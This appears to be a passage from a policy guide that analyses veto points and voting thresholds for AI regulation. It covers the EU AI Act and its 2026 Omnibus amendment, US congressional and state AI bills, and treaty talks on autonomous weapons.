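An assessor can find the pivotal government as in the seven-member council, by counting governments from the most to the least supportive of a constraint. The count stops at 15 governments if they have at least 65% of the EU's population. Otherwise it continues until the governments counted reach that share, or until there are 24 of them. If Germany, France and Italy are the three most reluctant, the pivotal government is the next most reluctant, even if it represents fewer than a million people. Supporters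 could also try to win over Italy, which would bring their share of the population to 66.35%. They could then lose Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia and still have 65%.

If the parties in a German coalition disagree about an AI law and Germany abstains, supporters lose the same 18.47 points as if Germany had voted against it.

Governments that fall short of a blocking minority can still postpone a vote for further talks. According to the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty allows this if they have 55% of either the population or the number of states needed to block. The population threshold is about 19.25% of the EU's population, so Germany and Finland together would be enough.

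### What the Commission and the Parliament can stop

The Parliament or the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. A Commission that likes an existing constraint can therefore protect it by proposing nothing, as the member at 90 could in the seven-member council.

The Commission can also make it harder for the Council to amend a proposal. The Council needs only a qualified majority for an amendment the Commission accepts, but the EU treaties require unanimity if the Commission objects, so a single government can block the change. The unanimity requirement does not apply during conciliation, a late stage of the legislative process.

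In the Parliament, a majority of the votes cast is enough at first reading. If the Council then adopts a different text, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 when every seat is filled) to reject or amend it. If the Parliament does nothing before the time limit, the Council's text becomes law. Negotiators usually avoid this stage by settling a joint text in *trilogues*, private meetings of the three institutions, before the Parliament or the Council takes its final vote.

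### Three large states and the rules on general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and governments settled the Council's position in December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. ChatGPT had appeared only days earlier. Over the following year, negotiators had to decide what the law should require of general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT.

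In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models, in a joint paper described in the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted no sanctions at first. The three countries had more than enough population for a blocking minority and needed only one more government to form one, so other negotiators had good reason to take them seriously.

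The institutions reached a deal on 9 December, after three days of talks. It kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful, but let companies use codes of practice to show that they comply. The duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine model providers, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The codes and the delay in fines resemble what the three governments had asked for, though that doesn't prove that their pressure produced them.

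On 2 February 2024 the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text unanimously. Germany had announced its support a few days before. France and Italy together have 28.37% of the EU's population on current figures, so without Germany they would have needed at least two more governments, with over 6.63% between them, to block the text. Blocking it would also have left the EU with no AI Act at all, at least for a while.

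The November paper is better evidence of what three of the governments wanted than the February vote, which on its own would put all 27 at the same point on the scale.

### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a bill to amend the Act. The standards that companies needed were late, so the Commission wanted to postpone the duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The duties would begin once it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready (SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026). The Parliament preferred fixed dates, which would leave the Commission no discretion over the start. It adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

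By late April the Parliament and the Council had agreed on the dates and on adding a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (The Next Web, 2026) traces the ban to a controversy over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The talks on 28 April still failed after 12 hours because the two sides disagreed about AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the Parliament wanted to leave these products to their own laws and the Council refused.

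Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed looser rules for industrial AI. Germany can't win a Council vote by itself, but Merz's party belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green negotiator, called the outcome "a German EPP coup". Whether or not that is fair, an assessor who counts only Council votes will miss that a government in the minority there may also be able to influence the outcome through its allies in the Parliament.

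Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. Under it, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can limit particular requirements for other products where product law already gives equal protection. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists most of the changes. The table compares the main ones with the earlier law.

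| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law | Machinery law, with equivalent safeguards |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take steps to support it |
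| Intimate images without consent, child sexual abuse material | No explicit ban | Ban from December 2026 |

The first four changes loosen the law and the last tightens it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) bans apps built to produce such material, and it also bars a company from marketing any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, unless the company has reasonable safeguards against this. This safety constraint on releasing a system passed as part of a bill to simplify the rules.

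The Commission's proposal had not included the ban. When the Commission proposes changing one part of a law, the Parliament and the Council can change other parts too, so a proposal to loosen a law also gives people a chance to tighten it.

The ban helped win support. Belgium told the other governments that its agreement was "contingent on this measure", according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026). But Belgium has only 2.63% of the EU's population and could not have stopped the package alone. The ban also cannot explain why the talks succeeded in May, because both sides had already accepted it when the talks failed in April.

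### The August deadline

If the negotiators had failed again, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. Because the default was about to become stricter, everyone who wanted a postponement had more to lose by refusing a deal.

Suppose the Parliament's negotiators value the postponement at 10 points, a full exemption for products at another 6 and the compromise on products at 2. In April they risk little by turning down the compromise, because there will be another meeting and the Council will probably offer it again. At the last meeting before August, accepting gets them 12 points, while refusing gets them 16 if the Council gives in and nothing if it doesn't. They should therefore refuse only if they think the Council is more than 75% likely to give in. The Council's negotiators face a similar choice, so both sides have a reason to concede late.

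Manufacturers had less to lose from missing the deadline than companies selling, say, recruitment software, because duties for AI in products were not due until August 2027. This may be why the manufacturers' allies in the Parliament held out in April. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act, and a collapse of the talks would have left the original date in place. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that they complained the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but they had too few votes to block the deal.

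The new law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, six days before the deadline.

### Who voted for the package

The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The votes in favour made up 88% of those cast for or against and came from 59% of all sitting members, so the deal had a majority by either measure. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that 135 of the abstentions came from three groups on the right: the European Conservatives and Reformists, the Patriots for Europe and the Europe of Sovereign Nations.

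These groups thought the package didn't loosen the Act enough. Under the basic model, they should have voted for it anyway, since it was closer to what they wanted than the existing law. One possible explanation is Ganghof's sacrifice ratio, which allows for an opposition party demanding more than a slight improvement. They may also have abstained because the package was going to pass without them. The Patriots went further and moved to reject the deal, which would have brought the stricter August deadline closer. Their motion failed by 468 votes to 135.

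Of the 46 Greens who took part, 35 voted in favour, although their group had opposed reopening the Act. They welcomed the ban on intimate images, which suggests that combining it with the postponement won some votes that postponement alone would not have.

By the time the Council voted on 29 June, little remained to decide. The ambassadors had confirmed the deal on 13 May and authorised a letter promising that the Council would accept the Parliament's text if it matched the deal, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Employment, social policy and health ministers adopted the law from a list of items that needed no debate. The minutes record no votes against it and no abstentions. Belgium and Greece supported the package but complained in writing that it postponed the labelling of AI-generated content.

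The Commission also complained about two deadlines the negotiators had set for it. Its opposition could have forced the Council to act unanimously, but the governments were unanimous anyway.

### Decisions the Commission makes under the Act

The AI Act leaves some decisions to the Commission. For example, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that figure by *delegated act*, which amends or supplements details of a law without sending the whole law back through the Parliament and the Council. It can also add uses to the list of high-risk systems, but it can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

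A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object. The Council needs a qualified majority, and because it is not voting on a Commission proposal, the stricter version applies. This requires 72% of governments, or 20 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the population.

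Delegation therefore makes it much harder for a minority to stop a change. Germany, France, Italy and Malta could block a bill that exempted more models by raising the computing threshold. If the Commission raised it by delegated act, those four would need at least 16 more governments to join their objection. In the Parliament, members who do not vote on an objection in effect support the delegated act. On the day of the Omnibus vote, 64 members did not vote.

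The Parliament or the Council can also take the delegated power back, but each needs the same majority as for an objection.

The dispute over products will return in delegated acts. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where product law can replace AI Act requirements. The Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about this date because it may not be able to deal with overlaps it discovers later. If its power to adopt these acts ends then, any later exemption will need a new law, which an ordinary blocking minority can stop.

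The Council of the European Union calls these decisions implementing acts in its timeline, but under the regulation they are delegated acts. The difference affects the number of vetoes, because the Parliament can stop a delegated act but not an implementing act.

### When neither side has a qualified majority

Implementing acts set out how to apply a law. Many of them, including any common specifications for AI, go through the *examination procedure*, in which a committee of government representatives votes on the Commission's draft. If an ordinary qualified majority votes yes, the Commission must adopt the draft, and if a qualified majority votes no, it may not. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can often decide whether to adopt the draft. If the draft concerns human health or safety, it must first go to an appeal committee, where governments vote again.

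The EU's approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, was due to expire on 15 December 2023, and the Commission proposed renewing it for ten years. Member states did not reach a qualified majority for or against the proposal in October, or in the appeal committee on 16 November, which left the decision to the Commission. It renewed the approval until December 2033.

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium abstained in November. They have 40.3% of the EU's population on current figures, so their abstentions would have defeated a bill in the Council. In the committee, their abstentions helped leave the decision to the Commission, which had already stated its preference.

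The same could happen with a common specification for testing AI systems. If Germany thought it too strict and abstained, the abstention would not stop it. To be sure of stopping it, opponents would need at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the population to vote no. The procedure would also protect a specification that most people thought too weak, as long as the Commission supported it.

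### How often governments outvote one another

Governments in the Council don't usually outvote one another, even where the rules allow it. Dorothee Heisenberg's *The Institution of 'Consensus' in the European Union* (2005) found that the Council took about four-fifths of its decisions between 1994 and 2002 without recorded dissent. Most laws pass because negotiators adjust the text until nearly everyone can accept it, or because the remaining opponents see no point in recording their dissent.

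Stéphanie Novak's *The Silence of Ministers* (2013) supports the second explanation. Novak interviewed people involved in Council negotiations and argues that ministers who lack a blocking minority often avoid voting no because they don't want to be seen to lose. A unanimous result may therefore hide opposition, and an assessor should look for it in written statements and earlier negotiating papers.

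The meeting that adopted the Omnibus also adopted two laws that some governments did not support. Six governments voted against or abstained on a regulation about farmers' contracts, but they represented only 26.86% of the population, too little to block it. Three voted against or abstained on a regulation about scrapped cars, too few to block it whatever their populations. Under unanimity, each law would have failed if the governments that voted against it had kept to their votes.

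Qualified majority seems to speed up decisions. Heiner Schulz and Thomas König, in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), studied Commission proposals from the 1980s and 1990s. Decisions took less time where the Council used qualified majority instead of unanimity, and more time where the Parliament had a larger role. Some of the apparent effect of the voting rule may come from the subject matter, because governments have kept unanimity for subjects they guard closely, such as taxation, and these might take longer under any rule.

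The speed of the two AI laws depended on much more than the voting rule. Under the same rule, the AI Act took 37 months from the Commission's proposal to the Council's adoption, and the Omnibus took just over seven. The Omnibus amended an existing law and had a deadline that most governments and members of the Parliament wanted to avoid.

### What adoption and repeal require

Adopting or repealing an article of the AI Act requires a Commission proposal, a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council. The requirements differ for constraints that the Act lets the Commission adjust.

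| Where the constraint is | Who must support a change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An article of the Act, such as the ban on intimate-image systems | Commission, Parliament and Council | The Commission, a majority in the Parliament or a blocking minority in the Council |
| The computing threshold or the list of high-risk uses | Commission | A majority of all members of the Parliament, or 20 governments with 65% of the population |
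| A common specification | Commission, after a committee vote | 15 governments with 65% of the population |

A new ban needs the agreement of all three institutions, but any one of them can then prevent its repeal. If a future Commission proposed repealing the ban on intimate-image systems and the Parliament agreed, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, with 36.36% of the EU's population, could still block the repeal in the Council. A drafter who wants a constraint to last should therefore put it in an article. But if the constraint depends on a technical figure that will go out of date, letting the Commission adjust the figure is probably worth the loss of protection.

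When the EU fails to adopt a constraint, member states aren't always free to adopt it themselves. The AI Act aims to create a single market for AI and limits the additional restrictions that national governments can impose on the systems it covers. A government that loses in the Council may therefore be unable to apply the stricter rule at home.

Opponents of a constraint may also settle for less than repeal. The Omnibus kept most of the high-risk duties in the Act but postponed them, and no government voted against it. Postponing them again would require another law, which four governments with more than 35% of the EU's population could block to keep the December 2027 start date for stand-alone systems.

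## Judging the US Congress and the states

An EU government that loses a vote on AI may be unable to apply a stricter rule at home, but an American state usually can, unless Congress overrides the state's law. Supporters of an AI constraint in the United States can therefore pursue it through Congress or through the states, and the federal route has more veto points.

### A federal bill, stage by stage

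In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting independents who sit with them. According to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026), they have won 260 of the 435 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans, with two races still uncalled.

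Suppose every Democrat supports a bill that bars companies from releasing a large AI model until a federal agency has tested it. The bill first goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether members will debate and vote on it. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a petition, but they rarely do. The pivotal person at this stage is usually the chair, who belongs to the majority party.

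The bill then needs 218 votes in the full House if every member votes. Democrats could lose 42 of their own party's votes and still pass it, so the pivotal member is a fairly moderate Democrat.

The Senate can pass a bill by simple majority, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. This threshold is based on the number of sitting senators rather than the number voting, so an absence has the same effect as a "no" vote. With 56 Democrats in favour, the pivotal senator is the fourth most supportive Republican.

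The president can then sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime, in which case it dies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

| Stage | Votes needed if all vote | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes the bill | 218 | 260 | None |
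| Senate ends debate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passes the bill | 51 | 56 | None |
| House overrides a veto | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate overrides a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win both uncalled races, the override in the House takes 28 Republicans instead of 30.

The president's position determines which of these numbers matters. If President Donald Trump would sign the bill, its supporters need four Republican senators to end debate. If he would veto it, they need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override him. An assessor should therefore find out whether the president would sign the bill before counting votes in the Senate.

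The assumption that all Democrats support the bill is generous. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally favour heavier regulation than Republicans do, but that both parties are internally divided. The bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democratic senator who does not support it.

### Will the Senate keep the 60-vote rule?

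The Senate's filibuster rule was still in force at the start of December 2026, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* A simple majority of senators can override the written rule by setting a precedent, without passing a law, as Democrats did for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

Democrats would need 51 of their own votes to abolish the filibuster, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie in the Republicans' favour, so they can lose five of their 56 senators. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) names four of these senators who publicly oppose abolishing the rule outright: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. Two more opponents would be enough to save it. Chuck Schumer, the newly elected Democratic leader, avoided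 a question about abolition on 1 December (Stella, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, 2026).

Smaller changes seem to have more support. Senators could require a bill's opponents to keep talking to block it, or exempt some kinds of bill from the rule. An exemption could in principle cover AI bills.

Republicans faced the same choice while they had the majority. Trump wanted them to abolish the rule to pass a voter identification bill, and Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes senators putting their positions in writing under that pressure. The rule survived under both parties, which suggests that some senators value it even when it blocks their own side, perhaps because they expect to be in the minority again.

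Abolishing the filibuster would do little to help pass a strict AI bill that Trump opposes. He can veto bills until January 2029, and the Democrats will still be 11 votes short of overriding him in the Senate.

### Banning superintelligence, and keeping the ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. If 16 of the 56 Democrats found this too strict, the bill would need 20 Republicans to end debate. Casar has since made it a priority to pass a narrower ban that covers only AI that builds better AI. More of the senators near the pivotal position might accept that.

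Suppose a ban becomes law, and its opponents later win the presidency, the House and 55 Senate seats. They still can't repeal it without five senators from the other side.

They may be able to weaken it with fewer votes, though. Under a procedure called *budget reconciliation*, a bill about taxes and spending can pass the Senate by simple majority, because the law limits how long senators can debate it. In 2017 Republicans lacked the votes to repeal the rule that Americans must have health insurance, so they used a budget bill to cut the penalty to zero and left the rule itself in the law. An AI constraint enforced through a tax could be weakened the same way. A prohibition enforced by the courts is safer, because reconciliation bars provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

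A ban that depends on a new department also needs money every year. If Congress doesn't fund the department, the ban remains in force but nobody checks whether companies are obeying it.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

The 60-vote rule also makes it hard for Congress to cancel state AI laws. Federal law can *pre-empt* state law, which means it stops states from applying their own rules on a subject. In 2025 Republicans had 53 senators, so an ordinary bill to pre-empt state AI laws would have needed seven Democratic votes.

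House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill, Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the package 215 to 214 in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone would have defeated the package, so including the moratorium in it probably got the moratorium through the House.

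The moratorium needed a budgetary purpose to be exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule. Senator Ted Cruz and his colleagues therefore linked it to federal broadband money, which states could lose if they regulated AI. Supporters then needed only 50 senators and the vice president. But removing the moratorium from the package also took only a simple majority, so four Republicans and all 47 Democrats could do it together.

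Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the moratorium entirely. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

The Senate vote overstates support for state AI laws. Even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clearly going to lose. Like the EU ministers in Novak's interviews, senators had little reason to go on record for a losing position. By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another bill to attach the proposal to, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An assessor who took the vote at face value would not have expected this.

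The state laws survived in July because a few Republicans disagreed with their party. Many Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium, since it would have limited their own states. The 60-vote rule did not protect the laws, because it did not apply under the budget procedure.

### Pre-emption since then

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. Such an order instructs federal agencies but doesn't repeal any state's law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The argument is strong for a president acting alone but weaker for agencies, because Congress can authorize an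 agency to override state rules, and the courts decide whether Congress has done so.

Members of Congress have also tried to combine pre-emption with federal safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

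In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the first cosponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Its uniform national standards are meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

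A federal bill that replaces state AI rules can add a constraint in one state and partly repeal one in another. Suppose California's rules have a strictness of 30, Texas has no rules, and a federal law sets the strictness at 20 in both states. The law tightens the rules in Texas and loosens them in California. Two senators who want the same strictness may vote differently, because each compares the bill with their own state's current rules.

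Pre-emption may also be the best thing that supporters of a strict federal bill can offer Republicans, but it loses Democratic votes. Suppose all 56 Democrats and no Republicans support a bill. Adding pre-emption wins over 15 Republicans and loses 12 Democrats, leaving 59 votes, one short of 60. Limiting pre-emption to three years might keep a few more Democrats. When it expired, states could regulate again unless Congress renewed it.

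From January, a Republican pre-emption bill would need 16 Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate and at least 43 to pass the House. Republicans also lose the budget route, which requires a majority in both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the elections could bring a federal standard. Both predictions are consistent with the vote counts, since neither party can cancel state laws without the other, and a bill that gives each side something has a better chance than one that only cancels state laws or only constrains AI.

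### The states as a second route

In most states a bill needs a majority in two chambers and the governor's signature, with no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule. Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois. These are the states that have passed laws on the most advanced models, requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these requirements.

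A constraint also has 50 chances to pass, one in each state. If each state independently had a 5% chance of adopting it, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would. The true figure would differ because states copy one another. A national company may then have to obey a rule that only one state passed. Supporters of pre-emption object to this because voters in the other 49 states had no say.

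California's SB 1047 passed the state legislature in August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required them to be able to shut such a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The Assembly had approved the bill by 48 votes to 16. That was 75% of the votes cast but only 60% of the Assembly's 80 members, and a veto override in California requires two-thirds of all members, or 54 votes in the Assembly. The legislature had not overridden a governor for more than four decades, so this veto was in practice final.

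A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't forbid them from releasing a dangerous model. New York's governor also secured changes to a safety bill, but without vetoing it first. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators agreed to amend it.

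| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

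SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its largest fine could have exceeded $10 million.

### Did the governors weaken the laws?

New York provides the best evidence that they did. Over two-thirds of each chamber had already voted for the stronger text, enough to override a veto if those members voted the same way again. Legislators still accepted the governor's changes, perhaps because they belonged to her party and an override would have meant a public fight. Legislators who vote for a bill may therefore be unwilling to defend it against a governor's objections.

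The California evidence is less direct, because SB 53 was a new bill and Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047. In his veto message, he complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The bill he signed, SB 53, didn't fix this, since it also covers only very large models and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But it left out SB 1047's strictest duties, which suggests that their strictness mattered more to him than he had implied.

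Legislators may also weaken a bill before it reaches the governor. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits. A version of SB 53 from July 2025 would have required them from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement before the final vote. Wiener may have expected another veto, or he may have lacked the votes in the legislature. The text alone doesn't show which.

Illinois's SB 315 suggests that a bill can get a governor's signature without losing its strongest provisions. Signed in July 2026, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies already had to prepare for the California and New York laws by the time it was signed, so audits were a smaller step than they would have been in 2024. As with the president, the governor's own position also matters more than the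 power to veto.

None of the three laws lets a state stop a company from releasing a model merely because it is too dangerous. The states have fewer veto players than Congress and have acted sooner, but so far they have mostly required companies to disclose and check what they do.

### For and against the 60-vote rule

Greene notes that supporters of the rule say it encourages debate and gives the minority some power. For AI safety, their most persuasive argument is that the rule makes laws more durable. If 51 senators can adopt a testing requirement, the same number can repeal it after the next election. A company that expects repeal has little reason to build a testing laboratory or train people to run it. A law that needed votes from both parties has defenders in both, whichever party wins.

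Opponents reply that the rule stops elected majorities from keeping their promises. Independent Voter News calls it a nearly insurmountable barrier to major legislation when parties are polarised. Because every state has two senators, the 41 needed to block a bill can represent a small minority of Americans. The rule also treats policies unequally, since a party can cut taxes by simple majority through a budget bill but can't require safety tests that way.

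The argument that the Senate's 60-vote rule keeps laws stable is weaker when the parties share power, because a party that controls the House or the presidency can usually protect a law it likes without help from a Senate minority. The 60-vote rule makes the most difference when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, which is also when a new constraint has its best chance of passing. Since most federal AI constraints don't exist yet, the rule benefits their opponents first.

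Updating a constraint also takes 60 Senate votes, so 41 senators can stop Congress from correcting policy drift. A supporter of strict AI rules might reasonably accept a high threshold for repealing them but regret that every correction must meet it too.

### What adoption and repeal require

Congress can leave some of these corrections to an agency, but agency rules are easier to remove than laws. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority in both chambers, without needing 60 votes in the Senate, though the president can veto the cancellation. If the cancellation takes effect, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

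| Type of constraint | To adopt it | To remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | A House majority, 60 senators to end debate, and the president or two-thirds of both chambers | The same |
| Federal tax or spending condition | Simple majorities in a budget bill, and the president or two-thirds of both chambers | The same |
| Federal agency rule | The agency, if an existing law gives it the power | The agency, a court, a new law or, while the rule is recent, simple majorities and the president |
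| State law | Usually majorities in both chambers, and the governor or enough votes to override | The same, or a federal law that pre-empts it, or a court |

A state constraint is the easiest to adopt, but it can be undone in more ways than a federal law. Its supporters have to watch both the state legislature and Congress, where the budget and defence bills need as much attention as the AI bills.

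## Judging a treaty body: consensus compared with majority voting

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and most treaties let members leave, whereas Congress can bind Texas even if both Texan senators vote no. An AI treaty could therefore win a vote easily and still not constrain the countries that build the most advanced systems.

### Why governments insist on consensus

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so the 97 least populous could outvote the rest while representing a small fraction of the world's people. Large countries don't want such a majority writing rules for their armies or industries. Small countries often like consensus too, because it gives them a veto that weighted voting would not. Governments also have to carry out treaties themselves, and a government that agreed to a rule is more likely to obey it than one that lost the vote.

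Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described the drawback of requiring consensus in a 1980 book on managing fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. According to his "law of the least ambitious program", if a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. In the seven-member council, that party is the member at 10, who rejects any constraint of 20 or more when no rule is in force.

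Because the law has two conditions, negotiators can avoid it in two ways. They can leave out the reluctant party, if the treaty is worth having without that party, or they can offer it something it wants in return for its agreement.

### Adopting a text, joining it and changing it later

When governments adopt a treaty, they settle its wording but are not yet bound by it. Each government then decides whether to join, usually by ratifying the treaty at home. Changing the treaty once it is in force may require a different vote. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets an international conference adopt a text by two-thirds of those voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments that work by consensus do so by choice or habit, or because a particular body's rules require it.

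The treaty banning nuclear test explosions shows how a country can keep its veto when the voting rule changes. In 1996 India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear technology, including India, have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

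An AI treaty with a similar clause naming the United States and China would give each of them a veto after the vote. Without it, the first countries to join would have to obey the constraint while their rivals did not, which might discourage them from joining.

### How many countries wanted rules on autonomous weapons?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a general agreement to which its 128 members can add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the members that join it. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). For more than a decade, they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

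A conference in Geneva in November 2026 had to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. Most countries favoured some action, but the size of the majority depended on the question.

| What countries supported | How many |
|---|---|
| Moving to negotiations on "an instrument" (UN vote, 29 October) | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining |
| A legally binding instrument (campaigners' count, August) | 130 |
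| A legally binding instrument (campaigners' count halfway through the conference) | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the experts' existing text | More than 70, including 66 CCW members |

The UN figures come from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an account of the conference in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China abstained. The other figures come from *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, both by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

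The UN vote overstates support for a binding protocol because "an instrument" can also mean voluntary guidelines, and because the vote included countries that do not belong to the CCW. The campaigners had a reason to count generously, but their mid-conference figure is close to the "nearly 100" countries in a Swiss news report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Even the lowest figure in the table includes just over half of the CCW's members.

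### How the mandate lost its content

Three proposals were under consideration before the conference opened. One, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, was for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that another, from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, was for 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

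The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that governments could revise the document as technology changed and apply it immediately, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is serious because policy drift is hard to correct under a high threshold, but a government can also ignore a voluntary document as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

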